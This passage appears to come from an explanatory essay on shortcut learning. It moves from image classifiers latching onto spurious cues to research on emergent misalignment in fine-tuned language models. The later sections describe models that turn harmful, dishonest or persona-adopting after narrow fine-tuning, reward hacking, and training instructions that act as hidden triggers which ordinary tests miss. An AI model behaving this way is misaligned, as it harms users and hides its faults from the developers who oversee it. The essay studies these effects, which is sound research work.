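The effect is easier to see in 50 copies of a standard network trained on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

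In these cases, a good rule may be among the many that score equally well, and training may return a different one. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut is more accurate than the intended rule on the training distribution. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and they may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. The classifier with the lowest risk on these photographs has to use the ink, so even a perfect search for the lowest risk would miss the intended rule. That classifier will do badly on patients whom no doctor has examined yet.

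### Predicting the choice with a two-part code

The amount of data can also determine which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict this with a two-part code. For N examples, the expected total length for a rule p is

L(p) + N × c(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule and c(p) is the average number of bits per label. As with the 50-bit and 200-bit rules earlier, a short but inaccurate rule wins when N is small. A more accurate but longer rule overtakes it at

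N = (L(long) − L(short)) / (c(short) − c(long))

Marty and colleagues predict that a network will switch from one feature to the other at about this sample size.

Suppose that the label depends on the shape of a digit, and that a rule based on shape is always right but takes 2,000 bits more than a rule based on the digit's colour. The switch then depends on how often the colour rule is right:

| Accuracy of the colour rule | Bits per label | Examples needed before shape wins |
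|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 2,500 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 4,300 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 24,800 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The last row describes the joined images. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so more data from the same source will never justify the longer rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with small networks trained to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In their first scenario, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time and its shape matched every time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape, as intended, when trained on more.

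The second scenario shows how more data can hurt. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right only 85% of the time. Half the images came from each of two environments with opposite links between colour and label, so colour alone did not predict the label. But each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, with a different set of 50 possible patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones.

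With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape, as intended. With more, they switched to the watermarks. This lowers the risk on new images from the same two environments, but the watermark rule is useless in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks. The preference for simplicity, which had prevented the networks from learning the intended rule in the first scenario, here favoured that rule until the sample was large enough to justify the longer one.

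Marty and colleagues repeated the experiments with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. As predicted, the networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less accurate, and took longer to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise.

This strongly supports the theory on these tasks, but part of the result is unsurprising because of how Marty and colleagues measured length. To estimate L(p), they trained networks on images where only one feature was informative, and added up the networks' excess prediction loss, in bits, before training had converged. A rule is therefore short if this kind of network can learn it from few examples, so we would expect networks to favour short rules when examples are scarce. The training-set size at which the network switches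 rules is a stronger test, because the prediction comes from measuring each feature separately. The theory also assumes a sudden switch between rules that use different features, but the real networks changed gradually and used a mixture for a while.

Length cannot explain every shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with two features that need one weight each, so neither is simpler. One feature always has the same sign as the label and has size β_c. The other has size β_s and matches the label's sign with probability α. Gradient descent favours the unreliable feature when

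β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

If the unreliable feature matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% larger than the reliable one. As with the minimum-norm solution in the previous section, the units of the features affect which rule the model learns.

### What each remedy adds

A remedy can reliably favour the intended rule only if it adds some information about that rule, and many standard methods don't. Teney and colleagues showed this in 2021 with collages of four images, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. They trained 32 networks from different random starting points, and all of them used only the image of a handwritten digit. Several penalties meant to improve generalisation made almost no difference. Shah and colleagues likewise found that neither averaging several networks nor training them to resist small changes designed to fool them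 made them use the complex features.

Teney and colleagues then trained a group of networks together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the input in similar ways. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each group when only one part of the collage was informative at test time:

| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
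| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Network trained with only that part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The penalty produced networks that used each of the four parts, but it doesn't show which part is the right one. Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best network for each column. Someone with a real task would need another way to choose, such as a few examples from a different setting or an expert who can inspect what each network uses. The improvement was also smaller on more realistic data. On the photographs of activities, the best of 64 networks improved from 64.9% to 67.1%.

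Lee and colleagues add this information in two steps. First, they train one network with two or more outputs, each of which has to fit the labelled sample, and push the outputs to be statistically independent on unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the classifier. Second, they ask for the labels of the unlabelled images on which the outputs disagree most. On joined images of digits and vehicles, one such label was enough to identify the better output, which makes sense because choosing between two rules takes only one bit of information. The chosen output got more than 75% of the recombined images right, while standard methods did no better than guessing.

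They also tried this on a sample of bird photographs in which every waterbird was over water and every land bird over land. Their method classified 82.4% of photographs correctly in its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks got 34.8%, and using the extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. So the labels helped little when neither network had learned the intended rule.

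Counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, put evidence against the shortcut into the sample itself. The two-part code gives a rough idea of how many are needed. Suppose again that the intended rule is 2,000 bits longer than the shortcut, and that the sample has 10,000 examples. If 1% of them contradict the shortcut, listing these exceptions takes only about 800 bits, so the shortcut plus the list is still shorter than the intended rule. If 10% contradict it, the list takes about 4,700 bits, and the intended rule is shorter. But to collect counterexamples, someone has to know or guess what the shortcut is.

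Collecting data from varied environments requires less knowledge of the shortcut, but it assumes that the intended rule works everywhere while shortcuts vary. It can fail if a shortcut is present in every environment. Lee and colleagues mention X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the thin tube that doctors use to treat the condition. Adding more hospitals would not help if they all use the same tube. The method can also fail if the network learns to recognise the environments, as it did with the watermarks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. It did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. This shortcut was possible because the sample included several hospitals. Making pneumonia equally common in each hospital's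 data would have removed the advantage of recognising the hospital.

### Shortcuts in current vision models

People can't always see the feature a network is using. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. In large collections from the internet, these traces correlate with the subject of the picture. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

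Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They then varied the share of images compressed with the setting for their class, and gave the rest random settings. As this share rose, networks became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. An engineer who tested the networks on a held-back part of the compressed collection would therefore have seen accuracy improve.

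The natural correlations are much weaker than the strongest ones in this experiment, but they seem to matter too. Changing the colours of training images, blurring them and turning some grey made a standard network much less sensitive to the traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic versions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The engineer uses these changes to add information about the intended rule, namely that an object's class does not depend on exact colours or fine detail. The gains may not come entirely from removing the traces, since sketches also lack colour. Stojnić and colleagues also added a layer that hides the compression settings to networks that were already trained. This often helped CLIP and similar models, which learn from images and their captions, but it sometimes hurt DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions and was less sensitive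 to begin with.

Models that combine vision and language also learn more visible shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that report objects that are not in an image, partly because those objects often appeared against similar backgrounds in training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models on the group where each performed worst and found that larger models are not a sufficient remedy. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most methods for finding shortcuts look for images on which a model does badly at a particular task, so they do not cover cases where nobody has specified the task.

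The task also determines whether a feature counts as a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression were better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs. When the task is to detect fakes, the faint traces left by compression are part of the intended rule.

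## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

The rule an image classifier learns depends largely on the photographs in its sample, whereas a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before anyone adapts it to a task. Developers often adapt it by *fine-tuning*, or continuing its training on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand requests with the replies they want. The examples may all be of one kind, but fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for every other request.

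### Insecure code and harmful answers

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies. The code in every reply had a security flaw that neither the user nor the reply mentioned. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. Some answers were far worse than anything in the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

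The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. But Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight because they drew interesting behaviour from the model. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

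Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. These models did not seem to become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher but would not slip it into the work of someone who hadn't asked for it.

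### What the model should have learned

At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples. One is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise answer as before. Another is to behave badly everywhere. Both produce the same replies to coding requests, so they have the same risk on new requests from the same source. The training loss, which is high when the model gives the sample's replies a low probability, is nearly the same for both.

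Suppose a company wanted flawed code to test a program that detects security holes. The intended rule would be to write flawed code when asked for code and to answer other requests as before, because the company was happy with the model's other answers. The sample has no examples of other requests, so how to answer them has to be learned from the company and the original model.

The correct generalisation may be narrow or broad, depending on what the fine-tuning is for. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for malware in English probably wants it to refuse them in French as well.

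In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported similar effects from data that looks harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then took on a 19th-century persona in answers unrelated to birds. This would be a mistake if the goal was only to produce old bird names, but it might be useful for creating a character in a historical game.

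Such effects are hard to predict from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. When they showed machine-learning researchers some of the datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from outside experiments, in which Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

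### Forcing the narrow rule

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why training leads to the broad rule when a narrow one would fit. They had already produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports, work that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), they first checked that a model could learn the narrow rule at all. They did this by training on bad medical advice with an extra penalty, so that the model minimised

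loss on the medical examples + λ × change in answers to other requests

KL divergence measures this change by how far the model's probabilities for possible replies have moved from the original model's. With a strong enough penalty on this change, the model gave bad medical advice but still answered other questions normally.

They could then compare a narrow and a broad solution, each a change to the original weights. When they scaled the two changes to the same norm, the broad one had lower loss on the medical examples, so the narrow one had to be larger to fit them equally well. When they added random noise to both, the narrow solution's loss rose faster.

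So the broad solution fits the data more efficiently and is more stable. Both properties help to explain why ordinary training reaches it. Gradient descent starts from the original weights, and nothing drives it to make the larger change that the narrow solution requires unless something like the extra penalty is added.

### Whether the broad rule is simpler

The experiment measures the size of a change from one particular pretrained model, so it does not show that the broad rule is simpler in general, or that the model followed Occam's razor to a bad result. "Behave badly" is shorter in English than "behave badly when asked about medicine", but the size of the change depends on what the pretrained model has already learned. If it already has internal features for villains and bad advice, learned from the text in which they appear, then a small change can bring them into use. A model without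 those features would need a larger change. In this respect, the pretrained model is like a programming language that has a short name for an elaborate rule.

The penalty that forced the narrow solution also measures how much the model has changed, but it measures the change in answers instead of weights. The narrow solution is the smaller change by this measure because it leaves most answers as they were. The smallest change that fits the data is therefore the broad solution if we measure weights and the narrow one if we measure answers. A company that wants to keep its model's other answers cares about the second measure.

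In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show how the size of a feature can determine what a model learns. They repeated the bird experiment with two small open models, but put the name Michael in front of every request for a bird. After training on 600 examples with old bird names, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of general questions from Michael. They then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same request and got a current bird name. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while other users rarely got such answers.

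They explain this with a linear model that has one feature for the kind of request and another for the name. In the first dataset the two always occur together, so either could be responsible for the old-fashioned replies. A penalty on large weights favours the request, because it is the larger feature and needs only a small weight to change the reply. The modern bird names show that the request alone does not produce old-fashioned replies, which leaves the name. If n_p examples have the name and the old-fashioned reply, and n_c have neither, the share of the behaviour that appears when Michael asks about something else is

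L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

where a and c express how strongly the penalty resists a weight on the request and on the name. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n_p = 5,000, L is about 3% if there are no contrasting examples and about 76% if there are 100,000.

The same thing happened with a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the label 7. It then labelled only 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5%. The correct examples led the classifier to use the patch as a shortcut, although counterexamples can also steer an image classifier away from a shortcut.

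The linear model shows that a penalty on weights assigns the behaviour to whichever feature is largest in the pretrained model, whether or not that feature is part of a simple rule. But the linear model has no feature for "everywhere", so it can't explain why GPT-4.1 took on the persona after seeing only old names.

### How far the effect generalises

If the broad rule were simpler in some absolute sense, most models should learn it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on insecure and on secure code, twice, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. In one test, the models completed a sentence that begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training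 on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting after training on insecure code.

Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models were misaligned both times after fine-tuning on code, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three more were misaligned once. Across these models and GPT-4o, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (r = 0.67), so results from small models offer little reassurance about larger ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of code, though some of the test questions were about harm and safety, which is close to what the medical data taught.

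They also tested the models at regular points during training. With insecure code, the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, by the last test before misalignment appeared. This counts against the idea that the broad rule is simpler, because we would expect a simpler rule to appear first, as the shorter rule did in the watermark experiment. However, the early tests might have missed a slight broad change, and with medical advice the misalignment appeared much sooner, when the models had learned about 39% of the task. Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of the seven insecure-code runs that became misaligned, while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

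Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether the models learn to "behave badly everywhere". They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The learned rule therefore seems to be broader than the fine-tuning task but narrower than "behave badly everywhere", and to apply more strongly to prompts that the pretrained model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data.

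The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, with the user asking for a function and the function returning the advice. Across the datasets they tried, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in code format than in advice format, although the content was the same.

The results from Li and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea of a single broad solution. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shift their internal activity in almost the same direction. Li and colleagues found this too for medical and financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

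*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to surface details. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in reply length. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

However, many of Ye and colleagues' datasets also worked on models of other families and sizes, although they had been optimised on one model with 1.7 billion weights. Pretrained models learn from much of the same text, so many of the same changes may be easy to make to each of them. This makes the measure less arbitrary than a programming language invented to support a particular conclusion, but it doesn't make the broad rule the right one.

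### Changing the cheapest explanation

If training favours whichever explanation needs the smallest change to the model, one can try to supply a cheaper one. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and remove it when people use the model. In one test, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how often a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, later used only one of these two habits when asked simply to be helpful and concise:

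| Instruction during training | English, in capitals | Spanish, ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| None about language or capitals | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

Without a special instruction, the model learned to write in both Spanish and capitals. When it was told during training to use one, it mainly learned the other. The method is somewhat fragile, since the 75% fell to 35% without the request to be concise.

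Some arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose the original model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1 in 1,000. Encoding the choice of Spanish then takes about 10 bits per example, and training can save nearly all of them by making the model speak Spanish in general. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the choice takes only 0.15 bits, so training can save very little. Tan and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere.

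To reduce emergent misalignment, they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example. This greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on replies that cheat a task's scoring (*reward hacking*), and on odd tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it, so they had learned something much closer to the narrow rule.

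The meaning of the instruction matters. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that did not mention errors failed. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that an instruction tends to work better the more strongly it brings out a behaviour before training.

Tan and colleagues also changed the effect of an instruction by training a model in two stages. They first trained it to reply in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German replies that all came with "You are Alice". It still replied in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Without the first stage, the same second stage made it reply in German as Bob too. The second-stage data was identical in both cases, and only the starting model differed. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the simplest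 explanation of a sample depends on what the model has already learned.

The class control fits this account, since a request for insecure code explains the insecure code. Inoculation also works in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking there, and inoculation reduced the misalignment. Training the model beforehand on documents meant to make it see reward hacking as more harmless did not reduce it, even though the model's answers suggested that it had accepted this view. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with the instruction present and almost never when it was removed.

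### The instruction as a trigger

A model can also learn to behave badly when a prompt resembles the instruction in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues revisited the class control and put the usual test questions inside text about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the class data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so on the plain questions. GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%. The control therefore prevented broad misalignment from appearing in ordinary tests, but GPT-4.1 still showed some when the prompt mentioned preparing for a class.

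Models trained with the instruction about an evil assistant similarly gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking, an instruction that has no such effect on the original model. GPT-4.1 trained on another dataset calls itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question has a particular format. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most runs, but when Dubiński and colleagues put the training instruction back, the rate was nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the one used in training, often made the model adopt the persona.

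Training a model on its own replies helps, because they are less surprising to it before training. GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. The same instruction then led to misaligned answers on 11.6% of unrelated questions if GPT-4.1 had written the training replies, and on 21.6% if another model had written them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds that inoculation made two of the six models in Wichers and colleagues' experiments more likely to comply with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

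Mixing ordinary data into the training set can make the trigger stronger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on reward-hacking examples with an inoculating instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, little more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When they replaced 80% of the examples with normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the inoculating instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction was only 4.5%, so a developer who tested only with that instruction would have seen almost nothing wrong.
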